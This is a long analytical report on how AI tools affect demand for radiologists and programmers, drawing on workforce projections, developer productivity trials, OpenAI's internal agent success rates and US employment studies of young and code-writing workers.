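| Share of time spent reading | Reading twice as fast: extra cases | Radiologists needed | Reading takes no time: extra cases | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (Vancouver) | 22% | 82 | 56% | 64 |
| 48% (Britain) | 32% | 76 | 92% | 52 |
| 80% (Langlotz's test) | 67% | 60 | 400% | 20 |

Even with the Vancouver share, hospitals would need 18 percent fewer radiologists if AI doubled reading speed and the number of scans did not rise. Radiologists' other tasks make the loss smaller but do not prevent it. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when AI automates one or two of a doctor's tasks, "you just expand the time you spend on the other tasks". That may be true of a doctor who already has a job. But a hospital would keep the same number of radiologists only if it wanted the extra consultations and teaching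 enough to pay for them, and the time studies give no evidence that it would.

The number of scans would have to grow by at least 22 percent to keep all 100 radiologists employed. The true figure is probably higher, because the formula assumes that radiologists' other work grows in proportion to the number of scans, and some of it, such as meetings, does not. If half of that other work stays fixed, a radiologist with the faster software could read 36 percent more scans.

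When Langlotz raised the share of time spent reading to 80 percent, his own estimate of the hours saved rose only from 33 to 35 percent. His model already assumes that AI will save time on other tasks, including 60 percent of the time radiologists spend choosing scanning protocols, so moving hours from those tasks to reading makes less difference than it does in the table.

### What filled the gap

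The number of scans in the United States has grown since 2018 by about the amount required in the first row of the table. That growth mattered even without AI doubling reading speed. The number of scans grew faster than the number of radiologists, and existing radiologists read more. Better software may have helped, but the British departments' answers suggest it did not help much.

A larger and older population accounts for the smaller part of the increase in scans. *Projected US Imaging Utilization, 2025 to 2055*, by Christensen, Drake and colleagues, combined insurance claims from 2018 to 2022 with the Census Bureau's population projections. If people keep having scans at today's rates, the number of scans will grow by 16.9 to 26.9 percent by 2055, depending on the type, according to Applied Radiology's *Studies Shed Light on Future Radiologist Workforce Shortage*. That is 0.5 to 0.75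 percent a year over 32 years. The recent increase of 25 percent in about seven years is 3.2 percent a year, so population change at the projected rate would explain only about a fifth of it. The true share may be somewhat larger, because the country may have aged faster in those years than it will on average until 2055.

Most of the rest must come from more scans per patient. The clearest example is British emergency departments, which ordered twice as many CT scans in 2023/24 as in 2016/17, while visits per 100,000 people stayed about the same. The Royal College of Radiologists attributes the general rise in imaging partly to new clinical guidelines that call for more scans. It also thinks doctors sometimes order a scan when they should examine the patient or ask a senior colleague. Some of the demand that protects radiologists' jobs is therefore, in the College's view, for scans patients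 do not need, and a health system short of money could try to cut it.

AI may have added to radiologists' work. René Vidal, a professor of engineering and radiology at the University of Pennsylvania, told CNN that AI lets an MRI machine produce a good image from fewer measurements, so a hospital can scan more patients in the same time. Each of those patients needs a report. Two-fifths of British departments use AI when taking images. One clinical director told the College that the department had doubled its scanning capacity in five years and lost three radiologists. The scale of the effect is unknown, and the growth in scans began long before these tools were common.

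Technologists, who operate the scanners, are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, about 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. Over the past year employers there made about one hire for every four postings. Hospitals that cannot staff their scanners send fewer images to radiologists, so easing the technologist shortage could worsen the radiologists' backlog.

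Retirements and other departures raised the number of vacancies but not the amount of work. They help explain why new radiologists can find jobs easily, and would have made jobs easier to find even if scan numbers had been flat. The limit on training places kept the workforce from catching up with demand. If hospitals had been able to hire as many radiologists as they wanted, the workforce would probably have grown faster, with slower pay growth and fewer scans for each radiologist to read.

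### How much time AI would have to save

The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, the American College of Radiology's research arm, expects the shortage to continue for decades. Christensen and colleagues, who work with the institute, project that the number of radiologists will grow by 25.7 percent between 2023 and 2055, to 47,119, if the number of training places stays at its 2024 level, and by 40.3 percent, to 52,591, if places keep growing. The workforce would grow by 29.2 percent if radiologists left at pre-pandemic rates but by only 20.9 percent at the rates seen since, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), a gap of about 3,100 radiologists.

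These supply projections are close to the projected 17 to 27 percent growth in scans, so the institute concludes that the shortage will not change much. It does not say how large the shortage is now. The federal Health Resources and Services Administration estimated in December 2025 that in 2038 the country would have 90 percent of the radiologists it needs.

If supply is 90 percent of demand, AI would have to cut the time per scan by 10 percent to close the gap. That is less than the lowest of Langlotz's estimates, a saving of 14 percent within five years. But the calculation depends on people having no more scans each than they do now. Suppose instead that scans go on growing by 3.2 percent a year and radiologists by 1.2 percent, as they have recently, and that the 10 percent gap already exists today:

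| Assumption about scans | Time per scan that AI must save |
|---|---|
| No growth beyond what supply can match | 10% |
| Recent growth continues for 5 years | 19% |
| Recent growth continues for 10 years | 26% |

If AI reached Langlotz's central estimate of 33 percent within five years, hospitals would need about 18 percent fewer radiologists than they had. At his lowest estimate, hospitals would still be about 5 percent short. The present shortage therefore protects radiologists against modest gains from AI, but against much larger gains only if those come slowly, as Langlotz expects.

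A ten-year forecast for radiology went badly wrong, so 30-year forecasts deserve some suspicion. When the Neiman projections came out, one radiologist quoted in Radiology Business' *Radiologists skeptical of projections that rad shortages will persist into 2055* was "highly skeptical" of projecting the workforce that far ahead. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which projects only ten years ahead, expects radiologists' employment to grow by 5 percent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations.

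Britain has a 32 percent shortfall of consultant radiologists, so AI would have to take over about a third of their work just to close today's gap. Economic modelling commissioned by the Royal College of Radiologists assumes that productivity will rise by 1.9 percent a year, in line with NHS targets in England. At that rate the gap would take about 20 years to close, even if the number of scans stopped growing.

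## Coding AI and the forecasts about programmers, 2021 to 2026

Programmers have little of the legal protection that radiologists have. In the United States they need no licence, and regulators don't have to approve the tools used to write most software, so an employer can adopt a new tool on the day it comes out. Code is also easier to check than a scan, because a developer can run a program and see whether it works. These differences made it more reasonable to expect AI to replace programmers quickly than to expect it to replace radiologists quickly.

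### From suggestions to agents

GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many developers store their code, released a preview of Copilot in 2021 and opened it to everyone in June 2022. Copilot was a coding assistant that suggested the next line or a whole function as a developer typed, and the developer could keep or ignore the suggestion. Users accepted about 30 percent of the suggestions, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Copilot could not finish a job unaided because it did not run the code it suggested, so it could not check whether the program worked.

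ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a short program from a description in plain English. The user still had to copy the code into the project, run it and paste any error message back into the chat. The chatbot had no access to the project beyond what the user pasted, so it was little help with bugs that involved several files.

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that a chatbot generates a response, while an agent can also inspect and change files and run commands. Given a bug report, a coding agent can search the project for the code responsible, edit it, run the tests and try again if they fail. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex in April.

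The models behind the first agents were unreliable on whole jobs. In early 2025, OpenAI researchers tested two of their own models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on more than 1,400 software tasks from the freelance site Upwork. The models failed on most of them, according to Futurism. ITPro reported that they could locate faults faster than a person could but often missed the root cause when it spanned several files, so their fixes were wrong or incomplete.

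Within a year coding agents were much better. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in January that with two models from late 2025, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up". Johnston and colleagues, who did their work for OpenAI, found that in the first half of 2026 the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold, and the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. These figures don't measure how many of those tasks the agents finished.

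### Five forecasts

In January 2023 the computer scientist Matt Welsh published an essay, "The End of Programming", that compared programmers to dinosaurs waiting for a meteor because he thought traditional programming was headed for extinction (*Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, Communications of the ACM). He argued that AI systems that are trained rather than programmed would replace most software, and that AI would write whatever ordinary programs were still needed, with people at best supervising. In slides for a talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming* (Welsh, 2023), he argued that computer science was "doomed" because people are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs, and fifty years of research on programming languages had not helped.

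The second part of Welsh's argument describes much of programming in 2026 quite well. The first part does not, at least so far, because coding agents mostly write ordinary programs in existing languages. Welsh was writing about how people would make software and did not estimate how many programmers would have jobs.

Emad Mostaque, then head of the image-generation company Stability AI, told a 2023 conference in London that there would be "no programmers in five years," according to Goldman Sachs, which hosted it. The Decoder's *In five years, there will be no programmers left* reported that he said the same in an interview. The five years end in 2028, but by late 2026 the United States had more software developers than before he spoke, so nearly all of the predicted collapse would have to happen in the last two years.

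Mostaque supported the forecast by claiming that AI already generated 41 percent of the code on GitHub, which is hard to believe for 2023. *Echoes of AI* (2025) describes a survey in which developers who used an AI assistant reported that it generated a median of 30.5 percent of their code, and GitHub also holds code from people who use no assistant.

In February 2024 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a summit in Dubai that the industry's job was to create technology "that nobody has to program". According to Nvidia's account, he concluded that "everybody in the world is now a programmer". He said that for 10 to 15 years, almost everyone on a stage like that one would have told young people to learn computer science. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code* interpreted this as advice to do the opposite. Like Hinton, he had moved from a claim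 about technology to advice about training.

Some people outside the software profession now write software. OpenAI reports that over a quarter of the work that business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8 percent of work-related messages in a sample of ChatGPT users concerned tasks historically associated with another occupation, and that engineering tasks were among those that spread most widely. But this is still far from everybody. The Next Web cites data that put Codex use at roughly 17 percent of organisations and under 1 percent of individuals.

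The effect on programmers' jobs depends on what these new amateurs would have done otherwise. If an accountant builds a small reporting tool that nobody would have paid a developer to build, no developer loses work. If the accountant would otherwise have asked the company's developers for it, the accountant has bypassed them, as bank customers bypassed tellers when they started depositing cheques by phone. Neither of OpenAI's figures separates the two cases.

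The most quoted forecast came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on 10 March 2025 (transcript in Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the overall design decisions, fit new code to existing code and judge whether a design was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as those tasks remained, but said that AI systems would eventually take over "all those little islands" too, and that this would happen in every industry.

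Amodei's forecast about code was too early for at least one very large employer of programmers. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from just over a quarter in late 2024, and that engineers approved it. Unless the share rose above 90 percent and then fell, Google had not reached Amodei's figure by September 2025, when his six months ran out. He predicted two stages for jobs. The first, in which programmers keep some tasks and get more done, fits what had happened by late 2026, and he gave no date for the second. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, Amodei said that AI as a whole had advanced roughly as he expected, but that he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

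The last of the five, Matt Shumer, runs a company that makes AI writing tools. His February 2026 essay went viral, and Fortune printed a shortened version. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote, "I am no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job." He described asking for an app in plain English, leaving his computer for four hours and coming back to a finished product. He said the AI had written tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons and fixed what did not work. He concluded that no job done on a computer was safe in the medium term.

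Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, a reply with nearly the same title, agreed that AI can complete long and complex tasks at record speed but called Shumer's other conclusions irresponsible. Shumer's argument also has a gap. He said that AI had taken over all his technical tasks, but he was still running the company. He was also describing new apps, with no old code to fit and no existing users to upset, while most professional programmers spend at least some of their time on software that has both.

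### Shares of code and hours saved

The report that AI writes 75 percent of Google's code does not mean that Google needs only a quarter of the programming work it used to.

One reason is that writing code is only part of the job. AI may also be writing the lines that took people the least time, such as standard code for a web form, while people still write the few lines that take a day of thought. Someone also has to check what the AI wrote. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a developer works 40 hours a week and used to spend 16 of them writing code. The table adds these factors to the example one at a time.

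| Assumption | Hours saved per week | Share of the week |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes 75% of the lines, and all lines took equally long | 12 | 30% |
| AI writes the easier lines, which took half the writing time | 8 | 20% |
| The developer also spends 3 hours checking them | 5 | 12.5% |

In the last row, the developer could do about 14 percent more work in the same week, although AI writes three-quarters of the code.

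AI's share of code can also rise without developers writing less. If they still write 100 lines a day by hand and AI adds 300 lines for features they previously had no time to build, AI's share is 75 percent and the developers have saved no time. The extra 300 lines may be valuable, or they may do what 50 could have done. Either way, the share measures how much code AI produced, but an employer deciding how many people to hire needs to know how much human work AI replaced.

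Companies also count AI-written code in different ways. Google's figure covers code that AI generated and engineers approved. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a figure of 20 to 30 percent in April 2025, but only for some projects. The payments company Stripe counts pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. Each week it merges more than 1,300 pull requests that its agents produced with no human-written code, but their share can't be calculated without the total number of pull requests.

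The research group Epoch AI has tried to measure how much human effort the code represents. It had three AI models estimate how many hours each of 7,524 pull requests from the Codex project would have taken a person, and used the median of the three estimates. This is better than counting lines, because a long-winded change should not count for more hours than a short one that does the same thing. But the models were given only a description and a sample of the changes, and the method cannot show whether anyone would have done the work if it had taken that many hours.

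The share of code written by AI can understate its effect too, because agents also do work that produces no code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that several teams at the company used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

### Trials of speed

A more direct way to measure the work saved is to give AI to only some developers and compare their times. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did this with Copilot in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They asked freelance developers to write an HTTP server, a program that answers requests from web browsers, in JavaScript as quickly as possible. The developers with Copilot took 55.8 percent less time than those without it.

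That result would let a developer finish 2.3 times as many such tasks in a day. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), however, the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 21 to 89 percent, or from 1.3 to nine times as many tasks. Three of the four researchers who ran the experiment worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. The task also suited the tool unusually well, because everyone started with an empty file and thousands of programmers had already published code for the same job. *Echoes of AI* reports a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which about 100 participants did set exercises in Python. Those with an assistant were 42.3 percent faster, but these exercises were also short and self-contained.

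The gains were smaller in ordinary work. Cui and colleagues combined field experiments covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. Those with access to an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks a week, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). The gains went mostly to less experienced developers. Senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable improvement, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026).

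Counts of completed tasks can mislead because a developer can split the same work into more pull requests. In an analysis of two of the experiments, the estimated increase in pull requests was higher at Microsoft (12.9 to 21.8 percent) than at Accenture (7.5 to 8.7 percent). The researchers warned that these estimates were imprecise, partly because many developers with access to Copilot did not use it. Low take-up would also make the tool look less useful than it was to its users.

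METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR 2026). In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists for projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

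This result contradicted the forecasts. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 percent, and machine-learning researchers had predicted 38 percent, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The developers had expected to save about a quarter of their time, and after finishing the tasks they still believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster.

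METR examined 20 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, such as project size, quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. It could not rule out that the experiment's design had some effect, but the slowdown persisted across its analyses. The trial does not show that AI slowed programmers in general, because its 16 participants were experts working on code they knew very well, the people an assistant is least likely to help. A review of 39 studies, summarised in *One Developer Is All You Need*, concluded that the effect on productivity depends heavily on the type of task, the developer's experience and their familiarity with the code.

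The more lasting lesson is that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed. The developers were off by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work, which is a reason for caution about every later survey of how much faster programmers feel.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers finished 18 percent faster with AI and the new ones 4 percent faster, but both confidence intervals include no effect. The intervals run from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the returning developers and from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower for the new ones.

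METR thinks these results probably understate the true effect, because by late 2025 many developers did not want to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI.

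Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI would save 10 percent of the time on six of them and 80 percent on the other four. The average saving is 38 percent, but if the developer leaves those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures a saving of 10 percent.

METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them choosier. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR considers its data only very weak evidence for the size of any speedup. A later analysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated the speedup at 5 to 25 percent depending on the context, though some of its assumptions were deliberately chosen to favour AI.

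Developers turned down paid work on projects of their own choosing because they would have had to do half of it without AI. They may have been wrong about how much time AI saved them, as the first group had been, or they may have minded the tedium of working without it more than the lost hours. Either way, their refusals suggest that an employer who took AI away from them would have had trouble keeping them.

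In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown in a different group of developers. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

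### Checking the code

People still have to review AI-written code, and this has become a bottleneck. *Vibe Coding* cites data that the software-analytics company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Teams that adopted AI heavily may differ from the rest in other ways, so the data do not prove that AI caused the extra bugs, but they cover a very large number of working developers, which no trial has done.

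Extra reviewing can use up most of the time AI saves. Suppose each developer on a team spends five hours a week reviewing colleagues' pull requests. AI raises the number of pull requests by 26 percent, as in the field experiments, and each one takes 50 percent longer to review because it is longer or less familiar. Reviewing then takes about nine and a half hours a week. The extra four and a half hours are nearly as much as the net saving in the last row of the earlier table.

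In a Stack Overflow survey that the investor Tunguz quotes, 84 percent of developers used AI tools but only 29 percent trusted them. Two-thirds complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45 percent said that debugging AI-generated code took longer than writing it themselves. Such code is slow to review because it usually runs, and the reviewer has to find the case where it fails. Radiologists have the same difficulty with imaging software that is usually right.

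Most companies could legally save time by reviewing code less carefully, an option hospitals do not have. People keep reviewing code mainly because mistakes can do damage, so review is likely to decrease as the agents improve, sooner in software where a bug does little harm than in software that moves money.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

Some of the most detailed evidence on what agents can do alone comes from the people who build them. On 18 November 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", about the agents its own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main estimates of how often agents completed a task without human help:

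| Task | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | | 79% (August to October) |
| Writing code for running and serving models | | 25% (August to October) |

Monitoring a training run means watching for problems while a model trains, which can take weeks. Serving code runs a finished model for its users. It has to be fast and fit the company's hardware and existing systems, so a program that works correctly by itself can still be useless. That probably explains much of the difference between the two rates. The headline on *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) makes the broader claim that agents stumble on core software engineering. The 25 percent rate is for one specialised kind of code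 at one company, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a developer who builds online shops.

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so the rise since March may not come only from better agents. The rates also cover only the tasks that researchers delegated, so 46 percent of those is a smaller share of all tasks of that length.

The success rate determines whether delegating is worthwhile. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a person has to check the agent's result and do the task themselves if it is wrong. With a 79 percent success rate, delegating saves an average of 2.4 hours before subtracting the time spent checking. With a 25 percent rate it saves 45 minutes, so delegating loses time if checking takes longer than that.

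Agents' uneven success also changes what the job consists of. A researcher might spend ten hours a week on monitoring and ten on serving code. If agents complete 79 percent of the first and 25 percent of the second, 2.1 hours of monitoring and 7.5 hours of serving code remain, not counting time for checking. Serving code then makes up 78 percent of this work instead of half, and even perfect monitoring agents would save only about two more hours. According to OpenAI's September report, as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and limit how fast the work as a whole can go.

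According to that earlier report, over half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, which fits badly with Shumer's account of walking away for four hours. OpenAI sorted the agents' work into six kinds of research work, from deciding what to do to communicating the results. Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, which is close to what Amodei had said in March 2025 that programmers would still do.

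By mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. If an agent-day were worth as much as a human day, the organisation would have been doing about four times the work of its staff alone, which OpenAI does not claim. In the November report, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, that researcher thinks the agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). These are opinions about a hypothetical choice from people whose employer sells the product, and METR's first trial showed that such opinions can be far from the measured time.

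The agents were also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges its customers, the median researcher's use in October would have cost $2,400 a day, and the heaviest tenth of users would each have cost at least $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median use comes to $600,000, far more than most software developers earn. An ordinary employer would pay that only if the agents added more than a few more developers would.

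## Programmer employment, 2022 to 2026

Software job postings on the job site Indeed peaked in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out in November. By February 2025 they had fallen by a factor of 3.5, according to Gergely's newsletter article *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low*. On an index where January 2020 is 100, they rose to almost 230 and then fell to 65.

No other kind of work on Indeed went through such a boom and bust. In February 2025, postings for all jobs were 10 percent above their early 2020 level, while banking and finance stood 7 percent below and marketing 19 percent below. Indeed also misses some vacancies, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Gergely found 663 Microsoft jobs on the site when the company was advertising more than 1,000 that contained the word "software".

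### What ended the boom

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and by 2023 they were around 5 percent after more than a decade mostly near zero. Companies pay to build software now and earn money from it later, so higher rates make building it less attractive. A product that will bring in $1 million in ten years is worth about $905,000 today at an interest rate of 1 percent, but only about $558,000 at 6 percent. Higher rates most affect start-ups that depend on investors' money. Gergely thinks interest rates explain most of the drop in job postings, but not why Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, which were making large profits, also slowed their hiring.

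Those companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when customers spent more online. Crane and Soto used the payroll survey to follow industries in which more than a tenth of the staff write code. Employment there grew 3.8 percent a year before the pandemic and 4.7 percent a year from February 2020 to October 2022, then shrank by 1 percent a year. At software publishers, annual employment growth fell from 10.4 percent to almost zero. By mid-2025, employment in the code-heavy industries was about where it would have been had it kept growing at its pre-pandemic rate. That suggests much of the slump was a return to trend after too much hiring.

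A change in US tax law came at the same time. From 2022, American companies had to spread the cost of software development over five years instead of deducting it at once. Under the old rule, a start-up that earned $1 million and spent it all on developers had no taxable profit. If it could deduct only a fifth of those salaries in the first year, it would have a taxable profit of $800,000 and owe $168,000 at the federal rate of 21 percent, despite having spent everything it earned. Companies get the remaining deductions in later years, so the rule mainly hurts those that are short of cash.

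Studies disagree about whether the rule reduced companies' research spending. Crane and Soto cite one that found it did, and another, covering more companies and more years, that found no fall in in-house research. Gergely argues that the rule was not the main cause, because it applied only to companies that pay US tax, yet postings in Canada followed almost the same path as in the United States, and those in Britain and France dropped by similar amounts. Some American companies employ programmers in those countries, but probably too few to cause a drop across a whole national market.

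AI almost certainly did not start the slump. The only widely used AI coding tool in mid-2022 was GitHub's Copilot, which suggested a few lines at a time. But AI could have prolonged the slump if companies held back on hiring because of savings they had made or expected from it. Salesforce, for example, said it would keep its number of software engineers flat because AI tools had made them 30 percent more productive. Salesforce also sells AI agents, so it had a reason to make the gain sound large.

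Interest rates and overhiring affect everyone at a software company, including its accountants and salespeople, so a better way to look for the effect of AI is to check whether programmers did worse than their coworkers.

### The Federal Reserve study

Crane and Soto of the Federal Reserve Board tried to answer that in March 2026. They defined coding occupations as those that O*NET rates above 2.76 for the importance of computer programming, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ten include computer programmers (4.75), network administrators, database administrators and, less obviously, astronomers and physicists (2.8). Managers of computer departments fall just below the cutoff at 2.75.

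O*NET does not rate software developers. A model trained on the other occupations' task lists gave them a rating of only 2.28, so Crane and Soto assigned them a 4 instead. The study's "coders" made up 3.7 percent of American workers in 2022, or about 5.7 million people. Computer programmers and software developers are a little under half of that group, so the results for "coders" describe a wider group than most people have in mind.

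Crane and Soto then fitted a line with a possible bend in it to monthly employment:

ln(coders) = α + β₁ × post + β₂ × t + β₃ × post × t

Here t is time, and "post" is 0 before November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₂ is the growth rate before ChatGPT, and β₃ is the change in that rate afterwards. β₁ allows for a one-off jump. Across all industries β₂ was 4.9 percent a year and β₃ was −3.9 points, so the number of coders still grew by about 1 percent a year.

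To separate job losses specific to coders from those across their industries, Crane and Soto built a hypothetical series showing how coder employment would have changed if it had grown at the same rate as other employment in each industry. For example, suppose that 60 of 100 coders work for software firms and 40 for banks. Over a year, the software firms cut their other staff by 5 percent and the banks increase theirs by 5 percent. At those rates, the number of coders would change by 0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 5 = −1 percent. If it actually fell by 4 percent, 3 percentage points of the fall would be specific to coders.

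| Industries | Coder growth before November 2022 | Growth since | Slowdown | Slowdown specific to coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.9% a year | 1.0% | 3.9 points | 3.2 points |
| More than a tenth of staff are coders | 6.1% | −0.1% | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| All others | 3.9% | 1.9% | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |

So most of the slowdown remains after the adjustment, and it is about the same size in industries that depend on software as in those that do not. This also makes the tax rule a less likely explanation, since the companies that do most software research are in the industries that depend on software.

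To give a sense of scale, Crane and Soto start with the 5.735 million coders in November 2022 and reduce that number by 3 percent a year for three years, which removes about 500,000. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, perhaps in management jobs that now involve some coding, so Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs.

The largest of several weak points in their estimate is the hypothetical series. Subtracting one set of results from the other shows that this series grows by about 5.8 percent a year in the code-heavy industries after ChatGPT. The payroll survey, which Crane and Soto call the better gauge of employment levels, shows those industries shrinking by 1 percent a year. The two sets of industries do not match exactly, but that cannot explain so wide a gap. If the payroll survey is closer to the truth, the industries account for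 more of the slowdown than the estimate suggests, and factors specific to coders account for less.

The results also depend on which occupations are included. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, nearly all the estimates stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant. Coders had already been lagging about 1 percent a year behind their colleagues before ChatGPT, and the 3.2 points are in addition to that lag. But the occupations least exposed to AI showed no similar slowdown over the full period.

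It is also unclear when the trend changed. The gap between coders and their colleagues widened markedly only in mid-2024, which would fit employers taking a year or more to act on what AI could do. But a formal test dated the change to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Crane and Soto doubt that Copilot had that much influence so early and suspect that the test did not separate the end of the pandemic boom from a later change.

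Even a perfect version of this method would not give AI's total effect on coders' jobs. Crane and Soto tried it on bank tellers from 1980 and found a large negative effect specific to tellers, although the number of tellers stayed flat because banks grew so much. If cash machines helped banks open branches, the method counts the teller jobs lost to the machines but not the ones added at the extra branches. It would also miss any jobs that coders gained because AI made software cheaper and their industries grew. Few of the missed jobs could be at the AI companies themselves, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employed fewer than 15,000 people, and even six times that number is under 2 percent of American coders.

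### Young workers in the payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The sample includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

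Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs.

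Older workers show no such gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19 percent figure covers young workers in all occupations with high exposure scores, including customer service, not only programmers. It hardly changes when computer occupations are left out. Employment of young software developers did fall, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues have written that this "precipitous decline" has various causes.

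The reported relative decline has grown with each revision, but part of the increase comes from a change in method. The first version, in August 2025, reported 13 percent, and a later one reported 16 percent. Both used a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm. The August 2026 revision uses the simpler comparison above, which would have given 15 percent for July 2025. By that measure, the gap widened by 4 points in eleven months, to 19 percent. Comparing the first and latest published figures would overstate the increase as 6 points.

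Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell because employers hired fewer of them. The rate at which they left those jobs went down, by at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. The losses were largest where people use Claude to hand over a whole task. Where they mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down, which is what new graduates bring, but adds to the value of knowledge that comes from practice. Their data fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

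### Interest rates or AI

The economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet have argued that interest rates could explain the pattern, because rates rose sharply just before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using an earlier study's estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates. Occupations with high AI exposure tend to react less. Construction, for instance, reacts strongly and has little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most exposed jobs did worse both in occupations that react more to interest rates and in those that react less.

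The August 2026 revision controls for interest-rate sensitivity when comparing the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap for young workers was 17.9 percent without this control and 17.8 percent with it. The gap has also kept growing long after interest rates peaked.

This answer is good but incomplete. The sensitivity estimates come from before 2020 and mostly reflect industries that make goods, so they may be a poor guide to how software companies reacted in 2022. They also do not distinguish young workers from old ones, and a hiring freeze mainly affects people who do not have a job yet.

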